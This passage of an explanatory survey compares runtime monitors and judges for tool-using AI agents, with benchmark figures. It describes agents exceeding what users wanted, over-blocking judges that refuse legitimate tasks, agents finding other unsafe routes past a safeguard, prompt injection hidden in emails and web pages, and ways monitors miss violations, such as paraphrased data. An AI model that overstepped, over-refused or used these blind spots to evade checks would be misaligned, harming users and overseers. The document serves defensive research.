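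The code GuardAgent generates makes the comparison exact, but a model still decides what to compare. GuardAgent missed 20 of the 100 violations among the web tasks, and its failures on the rule about films and music came from not connecting the request with the rule. Each generated program behaves predictably, though a similar request may produce a different program. A developer could save and reuse a program they find correct, which avoids both the variation and the extra model calls. These results come from GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, so the advantage over a plain judge may well be larger or smaller now.

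*ShieldAgent* (Chen, Kang and Li, 2025) allows for the possibility that some rules are wrong. It uses a language model to extract rules from long policy documents, then learns a weight for each rule from labelled examples. To decide whether to allow an action, it compares the case where the agent acts with the case where it does not. It assigns acting a probability of *eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ)*, where *a* is the total weight of the rules satisfied by acting and *b* is the total for not acting. It allows the action if this probability exceeds the probability of not acting by at least *ε*.

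Suppose rule A has weight 2, and a second rule, that the assistant must pay overdue invoices, has weight 1. Paying an overdue invoice of €1,200 satisfies only the second rule, and not paying satisfies only rule A. So *a* = 1 and *b* = 2, which gives probabilities of 0.27 and 0.73. With *ε* = 0, the system blocks the payment. If training had given the invoice rule a weight of 3, the probabilities would swap and the system would allow the payment. Weights are useful when a rule may be a misreading of the policy, but they don't suit a hard cap like rule A, which no other rule should be able to outweigh.

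Chen and colleagues compared four methods on web-agent runs, all with the same written policy and with GPT-4o as the main model. The table shows the results for runs in which an attacker had tampered with the agent's memory.

| Method | Accuracy | Harmless runs flagged | GPT-4o queries per run | Seconds per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One prompt with the whole policy | 73.3% | 7.6% | 1 | 6.3 |
| One prompt for each rule | 82.0% | 18.1% | 27.1 | 75.3 |
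| GuardAgent | 81.4% | 14.3% | 13.6 | 62.3 |
| ShieldAgent | 90.4% | 5.6% | 9.5 | 31.1 |

Checking each rule separately found more violations than a single prompt, but each extra question added another chance of a false alarm. ShieldAgent checks only the rules that concern the proposed action, so it makes fewer queries and raises fewer false alarms. Its query count excludes calls to two smaller models that it runs itself. It also takes the run's history as input, so its accuracy is not purely that of a single-step check.

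ShieldAgent was highly accurate on recorded runs, but a working web agent that used it still broke a rule in about half of its successful tasks on the software site GitLab. Chen and colleagues returned ShieldAgent's objections to the agent as feedback, and the share of successful tasks that complied with policy rose from 22.8% to 50.7%, the largest improvement of any method tested on that site.

### A language model as judge of each call

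Agents usually asked the user to approve their actions, but people judge these requests badly when they are frequent. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approved 97% of permission requests. It then paid 1,053 testers to do coding tasks and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, and the refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 requests. Claude Code's automatic judge blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers had less reason to be careful than developers working on their own projects, but the decline over a session suggests fatigue as well.

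Anthropic made the judge the default for individual and team subscribers to Claude Code in August 2026, and announced in October that it would extend the judge to most of its other Claude apps. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a comparable mode called Auto-review.

In Anthropic's published design, fixed rules decide the easy cases first. They allow read-only tools and edits to files inside the project, which the user can undo. A language model checks everything else in up to two stages. The first stage gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it would block, the model considers the same input again, reasoning step by step. The model receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It does not receive the agent's explanations, which might lead it to a bad decision, or the results of tools, where an attacker could have planted instructions.

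On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's employees, the first stage alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless calls. The second stage reduced this to 0.4%, but it also let more dangerous calls through. On 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, the miss rate rose from 6.6% to 17%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the judge had recognised the danger but misread the user's consent. For example, a request to "clean up" a piece of work does not authorise the agent to overwrite the work's history.

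This kind of judge covers actions that nobody wrote a rule for, which is its main advantage over AgentSpec. However, it requires a model call for each action that reaches it, and nobody can list in advance what it will block. Better information helps the judge catch more attacks. The safety company Apollo Research inserted synthetic attacks into recorded coding sessions, and Anthropic responded mainly by giving the judge more facts about the environment, such as whether a repository is public. The miss rate on these attacks then fell from 12% to 7%.

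An evaluation that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs gives some idea of how much such a reviewer helps. The testers planted malicious instructions in web pages and other content the agents would read. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol followed them to a harmful result in 19.03% of attempts with full access and in 5.83% under Auto-review. Attacks on Claude models succeeded in only 0.09% of attempts without Anthropic's judge and in none with it, so the judge had almost nothing to prevent.

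For the purchasing assistant, a judge is worth using on the text of an email, but not on rule A, which code can check in milliseconds.

### Two runs that end in the same action

None of these methods can enforce certain rules if the check has no information about earlier actions. Zhu and Wang demonstrate this with an agent that is repairing a failed software deployment. It may select a new version of the code that nobody has reviewed, record a review, and route production traffic (the requests of real users) to the selected version. Each of these actions is permitted on its own, but production traffic must never reach unreviewed code. Consider two runs:

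- Good run: select the unreviewed code, record a review, route production traffic.
- Bad run: select the unreviewed code, route production traffic.

The last action is identical in both runs, including its arguments. A memoryless check uses only the proposed action and a fixed set of rules, so it must return the same result for both. It either allows the routing and lets the bad run through, or blocks the routing and makes the good run fail.

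A memoryless check cannot enforce rule B, even by blocking the bad run at an earlier step. To let the good run finish, the check must allow all three of that run's actions, and the bad run consists of two of them. More generally, a memoryless check that allows a run also allows every other run made from the same actions, in any order and with any number of repetitions.

Making the decision random doesn't help either. Suppose the check allows the earlier actions and then allows the routing with probability *q*. It misses the violation in the bad run with probability *q* and wrongly blocks the good run with probability 1 − *q*, so the two error rates always add up to 1. The same is true of a language model that receives only the call. A more capable model or a different threshold can change *q*, but it can't reduce the sum of the error rates.

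Zhu and Wang's formal proof uses two actions, *a* and *b*, and a policy that permits either one alone but forbids *a* followed by *b*. A check that examines only *b* must either allow the forbidden sequence or block *b* even when *a* has not come before it. They present this as a case of an established result from access control research, which had shown by 1998 that the same operation can require different decisions depending on what came before it. The limitation also matters in practice for rules of this type. In their own test set, a memoryless allowlist let 33 of the 48 bad runs reach a forbidden state.

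### When the current state contains the history

Reading more of the current state helps the check tell the two runs apart only if it reads whether a review of the selected code version exists. Just before the last action, both runs have the same version selected, and production traffic is not yet going to it. A check that reads only the selected version and the traffic's destination therefore cannot distinguish the runs.

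If the deployment system records whether the review took place, an AgentSpec rule can trigger on the routing action, test whether the review is missing, and stop the agent. The proof no longer applies because the check now has different inputs in the two runs.

However, the stored fact records something that happened earlier. Let *g(t)* be the state that the check reads after trace *t*. Suppose two traces lead to the same *g(t)*, but the rule permits the next action after one and forbids it after the other. Then, as with the matched pair, the check must get one of them wrong. A check that reads current state can therefore enforce a rule exactly only if that state preserves every difference in the history that matters to the rule. For the deployment, the state must include one bit per version, and for rule B, a total for each supplier and day. A trajectory monitor would keep the same information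 in its own memory. Together, the component that updates the record and the check that reads it are a trajectory monitor, even if an engineer wrote the check as a single-step rule.

An existing record can do this job only if it captures what the rule requires. If the agent gets a review, edits the code and then routes traffic to it, a field marked only "reviewed" would still be true, even though nobody reviewed the edited version. The record needs to identify the exact version the reviewer read, for instance by a hash of the code, so that any edit invalidates the approval. It should also come from the reviewer's own account, since an agent that can fill in the field can approve its own work.

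Under Microsoft's specification, each evaluation is independent of the others, so the snapshot must include any information about earlier tool calls or approvals that the policy needs. If the program that runs the agent leaves out the day's payments, no policy written for the engine can enforce rule B.

Claude Code's judge receives the run's earlier tool calls, so the proof does not rule out that it could enforce such a rule. To apply rule B, however, the judge would have to find every earlier payment to the supplier, exclude the failed ones without seeing the bank's replies, and add up the rest correctly each time. A gate that keeps a running total from the bank's data has to do only one addition.

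## Enforcing rules over the whole history of a run

A trajectory monitor only needs to keep a short summary of the history and update it as the run goes on, rather than reread the whole trace before each action. For exact rules, engineers usually build the monitor as an automaton, a set of states with transitions between them. They mark some states as bad, and the gate blocks any action that would lead to one.

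For each proposed action, the gate computes which state the automaton would enter if the action took effect. If that state is bad, the gate blocks the action and leaves the automaton's state unchanged. Otherwise, it stores the new state and allows the action.

### Rule B as a counter

If the automaton for rule B tracked the total itself, it would need a separate state for every possible total, which means thousands of states for each supplier. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* describes a monitor called ContrAgent that keeps such totals outside the automaton. Ordinary code compares the total with the cap and passes the automaton only the result, true or false. The automaton then needs two states, "within the cap" and "over the cap", and the second is bad.

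In Ray's version of the running total, a recipient without a counter counts as zero, so the gate stores totals only for suppliers it has actually paid. Here are the three €900 transfers again, followed by a smaller one:

| Time | Proposed transfer | Total before | Total if allowed | Decision | Total after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | €900 | €0 | €900 | Allow | €900 |
| 11:30 | €900 | €900 | €1,800 | Allow | €1,800 |
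| 14:00 | €900 | €1,800 | €2,700 | Block | €1,800 |
| 14:05 | €700 | €1,800 | €2,500 | Allow | €2,500 |

The last row shows why the gate must undo its calculation after it blocks a call. If it left the total at €2,700, it would refuse the €700 transfer, which rule B permits. To avoid this, ContrAgent removes a refused call from the trace it monitors.

Parallel calls can cause the opposite error. Suppose the total is €1,800 and the assistant proposes two €600 transfers at the same time. If the gate checks both before updating the total, each appears to bring it to €2,400, but together they bring it to €3,000. The gate therefore has to check and update the total in one indivisible step.

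Checking each action takes a lookup, an addition and a comparison, however long the run has been. On a laptop, ContrAgent's checks added 0.16 milliseconds per call in one of its tests.

### Rules about order

"Authenticate before access" also needs two ordinary states. The automaton starts in "not authenticated", where any attempt to open a customer's record leads to a bad state. A successful login moves it to "authenticated", where opening the record is allowed. The transition has to depend on the result of the login, because a login attempt can fail.

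The rule "send nothing after revocation" allows sending until the user revokes access and forbids it afterwards. The agent doesn't revoke access itself, so the gate has to receive the revocation as an event from outside. If the revocation waits in a queue for a minute, the agent can keep sending for that minute.

Engineers often write such rules in temporal logic, which adds operators such as *always*, *eventually*, *next* and *until* to ordinary logic. The revocation rule becomes "always, if the user revokes access, then from that point on the agent never sends". A standard procedure turns a formula about finite traces into an automaton that accepts exactly the traces that satisfy it.

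ContrAgent uses a method called progression, which avoids building the whole automaton. After each action, the monitor rewrites the formula into what the rest of the run must satisfy. The formula stays the same until revocation, when it gains the condition "never send", so a proposed email then makes it false.

A single "authenticated" state is too coarse for an agent that serves many customers, because logging in as one customer must not give access to another's orders. The monitor can keep a separate automaton for each customer, much as rule B has a separate total for each supplier. It can also use a logic with variables, in which a rule can require the logged-in customer to be the order's owner. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* uses such a logic through MonPoly, an existing monitor for temporal rules about data.

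Some order rules require a later action, such as a confirmation after every refund. The gate cannot enforce such a rule by blocking a single call, because the confirmation could still come while the session continues. ContrAgent keeps the required action pending and reminds the agent at the end of the session. If the agent still does not send the confirmation, ContrAgent records a violation.

### Labels that follow data

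To keep customer data inside the company, an order rule could forbid all external email after the agent has read a customer record. But an agent that read one record in the morning could not email any supplier for the rest of the run. Labels allow a narrower rule. When the database returns a record, the monitor labels its values as customer data. When the agent later proposes an email to someone outside the company, the monitor searches the text for labelled values and blocks the email if it finds any.

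The language model between the two steps is the weak point because it can paraphrase, translate or encode a record, and a search for the original values will then fail. A stricter monitor would label everything the model writes after reading the record. This would catch the altered versions, but it would also block legitimate actions, as the order rule does.

Labels can also mark data that an attacker may have written. ContrAgent labels values that came from a tool's output and that the user never mentioned. It blocks a call with side effects if the call's target carries the label and is not among the task's legitimate targets. For instance, it would stop a payment to an account number that appeared only in an incoming email.

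*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* tests this on AgentDojo, a benchmark that hides malicious instructions in emails, calendar entries and search results. Across recorded runs of 22 models, the labels reduced the share of successful attacks from 18.0% to 5.3%. In 82% of the attacks that got through, the agent made no malicious tool call; some only distracted it from its task, and others affected only its written reply. In the rest, the agent called a tool with values that were legitimate in themselves.

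These figures are probably better than a company could expect at first. ContrAgent took its list of legitimate targets partly from the benchmark's record of what each task should change, whereas a company would have to compile its own list. The test also replayed old runs and counted an attack as stopped at the first block, but a live agent might then have tried another way.

Labels are reliable only if the record of where the data came from is reliable. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* concludes that rules that depend on history can't be enforced without trustworthy records of origin.

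### How Agent-C checks a call while the model writes it

Kamath and colleagues built a monitor called Agent-C that works with the model while it generates a tool call. Its rule language has five basic forms:

- *Before*: whenever the agent calls one tool, it must already have called another.
- *After*: whenever the agent calls one tool, it must call another later.
- *Seq*: the run must contain one call followed by another.
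- *Forall*: every call to a tool must meet a condition.
- *Exists*: the run must contain at least one call that meets a condition.

The conditions can refer to arguments, to the results of earlier calls and to the current state of the tools, such as who owns an order. Agent-C translates each rule into first-order logic, which has variables and the phrases "for every" and "there exists". In simplified form, the rule that an agent must identify a customer before opening an order becomes:

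*for every time t, if the agent opens order o at t, there exists an earlier time t′ at which it looked up a customer and the result was the owner of o.*

In one test, a customer asks to return a digital camera and gives an order number. The agent opened the order and disclosed its details without identifying the customer, even though it was running under DynaGuard, a language model that judges actions against a written policy. Agent-C handles such a request in these steps:

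1. The model begins a call to open the order. Agent-C reads the tool name and arguments as they appear, and makes the model redo any argument of the wrong type.
2. When the call is complete, Agent-C looks up the facts that the rule needs, here the order's owner.
3. It adds the call to a copy of the trace, as if the call had already happened, and translates this trace into logic too.
4. A solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all hold together, tests whether any continuation of the trace satisfies the rules. None does, because later calls cannot put a customer lookup into the past.
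5. Agent-C deletes the call and has the model generate another, with a penalty on repeating the rejected one. If the model now looks up the customer, the solver accepts the call and the tool runs.
6. The model proposes to open the order again. This time the trace contains the lookup, so the solver accepts the call if the customer owns the order.

Agent-C runs a call only if the solver returns a definite yes. If the solver cannot decide, Agent-C blocks the call, which may stop a safe call but does not let an unsafe one through.

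Deleting part of a call requires the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next word or word fragment. Developers have these for open-weight models, which they can download, but commercial providers do not reveal them in full, so for commercial models Agent-C discards the whole output and prompts the model again. After a set number of failures, it inserts a harmless call that records the error for the model to use in its next attempt.

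The solver checks the trace once more when the model tries to finish. If an *After* rule still requires a call, Agent-C ends the run in an error state. Kamath and colleagues prove that every run that ends normally complies with the encoded rules. The proof does not cover runs that end in the error state, in which a required call may not have been made.

### Agent-C's results

Kamath and colleagues used τ-bench, in which a language model plays a customer and the agent has to help while following a written policy. The benchmark has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. They added 17 adversarial tasks in each domain, where the customer asks for something the policy forbids, such as a refund to a different payment method.

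With Agent-C, every model complied with the encoded rules in 100% of runs and caused no harm in the adversarial tasks. The table shows the results for two commercial models. A task counts as a success only if the agent completes it and complies with the policy.

| Model and domain | Compliance without Agent-C | Success without Agent-C | Success with Agent-C | Harm in adversarial tasks without Agent-C |
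|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, retail | 93.0% | 76.5% | 80.5% | 29.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0% | 42.0% | 43.5% | 11.8% |
| GPT-5, retail | 91.9% | 71.0% | 73.6% | 3.9% |
| GPT-5, airline | 71.3% | 38.0% | 42.8% | 2.0% |

The improvement was larger for weaker models. On the retail tasks, the open-weight model Qwen3-32B succeeded in 25.5% of cases without a guardrail, 9.6% with DynaGuard, 37.4% with AgentSpec and 53.3% with Agent-C. Across the open-weight models, average compliance was 37.8% without a guardrail, 73.8% with DynaGuard and 82.3% with AgentSpec.

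Agent-C made ordinary tasks slower. With Qwen3-32B, they took 480 seconds on average, compared with 333 without a guardrail and 409 with AgentSpec. Backtracking, which deletes only the faulty call, discarded far fewer tokens (words or word fragments) than prompting again. With the smaller Qwen3-8B on retail tasks, Agent-C discarded about 18 tokens per use of the agent when it could backtrack. When it had to reprompt, it discarded 257, and the success rate fell from 42.1% to 36.5%.

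### What conformance measures

Kamath and colleagues measure conformance by checking the trace against the same encoded rules that Agent-C enforces before each call. Given their proof, any result below 100% would have indicated a bug or a path around the check. The 100% result is therefore good evidence that the implementation works, but it provides little evidence about whether the rules express what the company wanted.

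In a test of machine-written rules, Claude Sonnet 4.5 translated the retail policy into Agent-C's language and added some checks missing from the hand-written version. The agent again reached 100% conformance, with the same task success as under the hand-written rules. A rule set that lacked an important condition could also score 100%, because the agent would comply with whatever remained.

Conformance also does not measure whether the agent did its job. An agent that refuses every request complies with any rule that only prohibits actions. In the airline results, conformance was perfect but success rates were about 43%. Dantas and colleagues report a more extreme case from a τ-bench study of another safeguard, which blocked 94% of unsafe actions. In most settings, fewer than 5% of tasks ended both safely and correctly, because the agents found other unsafe routes. That result comes from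 a single study and needs replication.

Task success can be just as misleading about compliance. When ContrAgent replayed recorded runs from τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, 97 to 99% of Claude 3.7's successful runs broke a rule against writing to the user and calling a tool in the same turn. This violation is minor compared with refunding the wrong account, but either one makes a run count as non-conforming, so an operator needs the results broken down by rule.

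### Tracking objects and events in text

An order rule can pass a run in which the agent applied the right steps to the wrong object. *VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that processes dashcam video for a self-driving car. It estimates how the camera moved, uses the estimate to pick out moving objects, and validates the final output. The policy also requires it to validate the motion estimate before using it, but the agent never does. Each call is acceptable by itself, and the run contains a validation.

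The VIGIL monitor records each call's action type and named arguments, whether it succeeded, and part of its output. Rules can use a variable to require that the object the agent is about to use is the one validated earlier. A language model drafts the rules from the written specification, and a solver checks each rule against the trace.

Li and colleagues tested VIGIL on 152 recorded runs, of which 72 broke a policy. It caught 69 of these, compared with 48 for a language model that judged the whole run and 34 for AgentSpec. It also flagged 8 of the 80 harmless runs, while the language model flagged 5 and AgentSpec 12. On SafeAgentBench, where a single call usually reveals the violation, VIGIL caught 234 violations and AgentSpec 231. As the theory predicts, looking beyond single calls helped much more on the recorded runs than on SafeAgentBench.

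The size of the gap between VIGIL and AgentSpec depends on how Li and colleagues chose the runs. They selected many runs because the documentation stated an enforceable policy relevant to what the agent did. They also let AgentSpec judge only the pending action, although a developer can write AgentSpec predicates that read the trace. Much of VIGIL's advantage came from tracking values. When Li and colleagues removed the arguments from VIGIL's records, the share of violations it caught fell from 95.8% to 63.9%.

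Some rules concern events that appear only in text, such as whether an agent greeted a customer before asking for a payment. *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026) divides the checking of such rules between a language model and a conventional program called TRAC. At each step, the model labels each statement in a fixed list, such as "the agent has greeted the customer", as true or false. TRAC then applies progression to the temporal rule to determine whether the run has satisfied it, violated it, or done neither yet.

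In three simulated environments, small models that only labelled events for TRAC did better than the largest language models that judged whole logs directly. Giving the judges a correct list of the statements that were true at each step did not reliably help, which suggests that they had difficulty following the order of events. In a separate test with artificial logs, smaller models began to fail when about ten steps separated two related events. Frontier models handled simple rules over much longer gaps but were less accurate on complex rules. All the models worked without tools, so these results do not apply to a judge that can write and run a program to check the order of events.

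A test of ContrAgent on customer-service procedures had a similar result. Without a guardrail, the agent completed 91% of permitted tasks but correctly refused only 32% of forbidden ones. Adding a second language model to judge each call raised correct refusals to 98%, but the judge blocked so many legitimate calls that the agent completed only 24% of permitted tasks. With ContrAgent, the agent also refused 98% of forbidden tasks and still completed 90% of permitted ones.

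| Monitor | What it tracks | Where errors come from |
|---|---|---|
| ContrAgent | Calls, results, counters, the origin of values | Data that the model has rewritten, incomplete lists of legitimate targets |
| Agent-C | Calls, results, the current state of the tools | Rules that do not match the policy |
| VIGIL | Calls, results, the same object across several steps | Steps hidden inside scripts, mistranslated rules |
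| TRAC | Statements that a language model extracts from text | Wrong labels |

TRAC's soundness proof assumes perfect labels. If the model overlooks a greeting, the program will follow the rule exactly and still reach the wrong verdict. VIGIL avoids such labels, but it misses anything that does not appear as a tool call. In one of its three misses, the trace contained only the agent's call to a script, which created an archive and then deleted the original file without the integrity check the policy required in between.

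### Missing rules and late blocks

Even a monitor with a complete trace and correct rules catches only the patterns that somebody wrote down. Suppose the assistant pays one supplier €2,400 a day for a week, in transfers of €800. The supplier receives €16,800, and the assistant never breaks rule A or B. A company that objects to that total needs a weekly cap as well.

Missing rules are common in real specifications. Li and colleagues ran VIGIL on 216 executions of published skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts for agents, and confirmed 34 violations. Some came from gaps between documents. In a package from NVIDIA, no document limited how often an agent could resubmit a failed computing job, so an agent kept submitting jobs that used expensive processors, a problem NVIDIA acknowledged. VIGIL could flag such a run only after someone wrote a rule that covered several skills.

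Exact monitors also tend to act late. They block the action that would complete a violation, and by then earlier steps may have removed every good alternative, as with the order at 16:35.

The three €900 transfers can have the same problem. Suppose they are instalments on a €2,700 machine, all due today, and the supplier refuses cancellations after receiving the first. The monitor for rule B allows the payments at 10:00 and 11:30 and blocks the one at 14:00. The assistant can now neither finish paying today nor cancel, so the order will still be open at 17:00 and break rule C. Blocking the third payment was correct under rule B, but the assistant could no longer follow both rules once it had sent the first payment at 10:00.

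Some monitors look ahead in a limited way. Alamdari and colleagues extended TRAC to sample what the agent might do over the next three steps and to intervene if a violation seems likely. For every model and environment they tried, at least one type of intervention reduced violations. Because the samples only estimate what the agent will probably do, they don't establish whether it still has a safe way to finish.

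Agent-C's solver checks whether a continuation that satisfies the rules exists, but not whether the agent could carry it out. If an engineer gave it both the daily cap and the duty to pay or cancel, it would still accept the first instalment, because cancelling the order later would satisfy both rules. Nothing in the rules or the trace indicates that the supplier would refuse the cancellation.

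## Detecting gradual drift that no written rule covers

Suppose the purchasing assistant has to summarise the month's orders for the company's outside auditor. It reads the order list, saves a working file, looks up the suppliers' bank details, merges everything with a short script and emails the result. Rules A, B and C all hold, because the assistant pays nobody and opens no orders. But the auditor asked for a summary and has received every supplier's bank details.

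Someone could write a rule against this leak after it has happened, but a drift score is meant to give a warning without such a rule. It uses earlier runs or a trained model to estimate whether a run is moving towards a violation, even though the run has broken no written rule. *SafetyDrift* (Aditya Dhodapkar and Farhaan Pishori, March 2026) describes a simple version in enough detail for readers to recalculate its main figures.

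### How SafetyDrift grades a run

After each step, the monitor summarizes the run with three facts. The first is the most sensitive data the agent has read so far, on a five-point scale from none to credentials, such as passwords. The second is the most powerful kind of tool it has used: reading, writing files, running code or using the network. The third is whether its actions can be undone fully, partly or not at all.

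These facts have 60 possible combinations. Twelve rules, applied in order, assign each combination to one of five risk levels: safe, mild, elevated, critical or violated. If the bank details count as sensitive, the auditor's task looks like this:

| Action | Most sensitive data | Strongest tool | Can be undone | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the order list | Internal | Reading | Fully | Safe |
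| Save a working file | Internal | Writing files | Fully | Mild |
| Look up bank details | Sensitive | Writing files | Fully | Mild |
| Merge the data with a script | Sensitive | Running code | Partly | Elevated |
| Email the result | Sensitive | Network | Not at all | Violated |

The first two facts can only increase during a run, so the state keeps a short summary of the history. In the formal definition, the third comes from the latest action alone. A run would therefore count as violated if the assistant checked a price online, read the bank details and then permanently deleted a temporary file, even though no data had left the company.

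### The chance of a violation within five steps

Dhodapkar and Pishori treat the levels as a Markov chain, a model in which the chance of each next level depends only on the present one. They estimated the chances by counting 2,375 transitions in 285 training runs:

| Present level | Next: safe | Next: mild | Next: elevated | Next: critical | Next: violated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 54% | 32% | 14% | – | – |
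| Mild | – | 74% | 13% | 0% | 13% |
| Elevated | – | – | 81% | 12% | 7% |
| Critical | – | – | – | 93% | 7% |

Let *m(h)* be the chance that a run at the mild level violates within *h* steps, and *e(h)* the same chance from the elevated level. A mild run can violate immediately, stay mild with *h* − 1 steps left, or become elevated with *h* − 1 steps left. Therefore:

*m(h) = 0.13 + 0.74 × m(h − 1) + 0.13 × e(h − 1)*

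Elevated and critical runs both have a 7% chance of violating at each step, so moving between those two levels changes nothing, and *e(h) = 1 − 0.93ʰ*. Starting from *m(0) = e(0) = 0* gives:

| Steps ahead | From mild | From elevated or critical |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.0% | 7.0% |
| 2 | 23.5% | 13.5% |
| 3 | 32.2% | 19.6% |
| 4 | 39.3% | 25.2% |
| 5 | 45.4% | 30.4% |

The paper reports 46.3% for five steps starting from mild, and rounding in the published matrix probably explains the difference. The monitor stores these probabilities in advance, looks up the one for the current level and intervenes if it exceeds a threshold. ProbGuard also learns a Markov chain from past runs, but uses a general-purpose model checker for this calculation.

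Mild runs appear more dangerous than critical ones because the matrix mixes different kinds of task. Mild states were common in communication tasks, all of which ended in a violation, while critical states occurred in every kind of task. Dhodapkar and Pishori therefore fitted a separate matrix to each of four categories. In communication tasks, the chance of a violation within five steps was 85.1% from mild and 96.9% from elevated. From every level, it was between 56% and 67% in data handling and below 5% in system administration and debugging. The monitor uses these separate matrices, so it needs the task's category as an input.

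### Why the model predicts that every agent will violate

*SafetyDrift* also reports that every unsupervised agent will eventually violate safety. This follows from how the model is built, because a run can never leave the violated level and can reach it from every other level. A run at the critical level has a 93% chance of getting through each step without a violation, and so about a 2.7% chance of getting through 50. That chance approaches zero as the number of steps grows.

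The chain has no state for a finished task. Suppose we add one, and at each step a critical run has a 14% chance of finishing safely and a 7% chance of violating. The chance that it ever violates is then 7 / (7 + 14), or one third. Dhodapkar and Pishori acknowledge that agents normally complete their tasks and stop, and they recommend using the probability over a realistic number of steps. In their data, 171 of the 357 runs ended without a violation.

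### What the detection rate measures

The runs averaged 8.3 steps and came from 40 tasks, ten in each category, which Claude Sonnet carried out with simulated files and tools. Dhodapkar and Pishori kept 72 runs for testing, 38 with a violation and 34 without, and compared their monitor with three others. One flagged risky tools by name, and the other two asked Claude Haiku, a smaller model, whether each action was a violation.

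| Monitor | Violating runs detected | Safe runs flagged | Milliseconds per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool names | 44.7% | 55.9% | Under 0.01 |
| Judge, current action only | 52.6% | 38.2% | 588 |
| Judge, with the last three actions | 57.9% | 47.1% | 646 |
| SafetyDrift | 94.7% | 11.8% | Under 0.01 |

SafetyDrift also gave an average of 3.7 steps' warning before the violation. Its time per step cannot include the time taken by the language model that the monitor is designed to use to classify the roughly 15% of steps that fixed rules don't cover.

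The comparison leaves out an exact rule based on the run's history. The violation labels come from the same three facts that the monitor tracks, so a gate could refuse any irreversible action that would leave the run with both sensitive data read and the network used. If it classified steps as the labels do, this rule would catch every labelled violation and block no safe run. It would act only at the last step, but still before the email is sent. Prediction is still somewhat useful because it gives earlier warning. With three steps' warning, an operator can tell the assistant to leave out the bank details instead of refusing the finished email.

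The labels depend on which tools the agent used, not on what it wrote, which also puts the judges at a disadvantage. If the assistant read the bank details but sent the auditor a summary that left them out, the run would still count as a violation, and a judge that allowed the email would be marked as missing it. Dhodapkar and Pishori acknowledge that this may inflate the violation rate for communication tasks.

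A bigger problem appears in the counts by category:

| Category | Runs | With a violation | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communication | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Data handling | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| System administration | 90 | 4 | 86 |
| Debugging | 67 | 2 | 65 |

By these counts, a rule that flags every communication and data-handling task before the agent has done anything would catch 180 of the 186 violations (96.8%) and flag 20 of the 171 safe runs (11.7%). These rates are almost the same as the monitor's 94.7% and 11.8%. The paper doesn't test such a rule.

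On the test runs, the monitor's alarms may match the two risky task categories exactly. Its percentages imply that it flagged 36 of 38 violating runs and 4 of 34 safe ones. If the 72 test runs include a fifth of each group, as the paper's sampling method implies, the two risky categories also contain exactly 36 violating runs and 4 safe ones. The fitted probabilities are consistent with this match. At a threshold of 40 or 50%, which the paper identifies as a good range, a technical task can never trigger an alarm, while a data-handling task exceeds the threshold from every level.

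The experiment therefore provides no evidence that watching a run detects more than knowing what kind of task it is, though the monitor may not have flagged the same runs as the category rule would. The communication tasks can't provide such evidence because they include no safe runs to distinguish from unsafe ones. Giving the model the previous level as well as the current one improved its predictions of the next level from 75.3% to 81.6% but didn't change detection or false alarms, as one would expect if the task category determined nearly every result.

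A company could not use the category rule as it stands, because the rule would stop every task that involves sending something. The monitor at least waits until the run reaches the mild level. A better test would include many safe and unsafe runs of the same task.

### Comparing actions with a reference period

SafetyDrift needs recorded violations to learn from. Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts*, describes a score that needs only a written contract and a sample of good behaviour. The contract has hard constraints, which the agent must never break, and soft ones, which it may break if it recovers within a set number of steps. For the purchasing assistant, the daily cap would be hard and a polite tone towards suppliers would be soft. The score is:

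*D = 0.6 × (weighted share of constraints broken now) + 0.4 × JSD(recent actions, reference actions)*

The weights are the defaults from *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026). The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) measures how much two distributions differ, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they don't overlap. The monitor computes it by averaging the two distributions, measuring how far each is from that average, and taking the mean of the two results. The first term of the score rises only after the agent has broken a rule, but the second can rise earlier if the agent starts using its tools in unusual proportions.

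Suppose in a normal week, 60% of the assistant's actions are searches, 20% are orders and 20% are payments. This week the shares are 40%, 20% and 40%. The divergence is 0.039, which adds 0.016 to the score. Breaking one of ten equally weighted constraints would add 0.06, so doubling the share of payments counts for about a quarter as much as one broken constraint. An operator who relies on the early signal should probably give it its own threshold, since it is easy to miss in the total score.

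The divergence also doesn't reflect anything that the action categories leave out. If the assistant normally pays three suppliers €800 each per day and starts sending all three payments to one supplier, the mix of searches, orders and payments stays the same, so the divergence doesn't change. That would explain the €16,800 that one supplier received in a week. The order of actions doesn't affect the divergence either, because the monitor only counts actions within a recent window. Identifying a customer before opening a record produces the same counts as identifying them afterwards. The constraints don't fill this gap, since the contract's evaluator checks each turn independently of earlier ones.

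Bhardwaj also proves a limit on drift. In the equation used, natural drift raises the score at a rate *α*, enforcement lowers it at a rate of *γ* times its current value, and random noise moves it both ways. In the long run, the score averages *α/γ*, which is 0.25 when *α* = 0.05 and *γ* = 0.2. The mathematics is standard, but it assumes that enforcement acts more strongly the further the agent has drifted, which is the main thing an operator would want to establish. The stated condition that *γ* exceeds *α* guarantees only an average below 1, and the score cannot exceed 1 by definition. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) discuss these contracts in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* and still list graceful degradation under deployment drift as an open problem.

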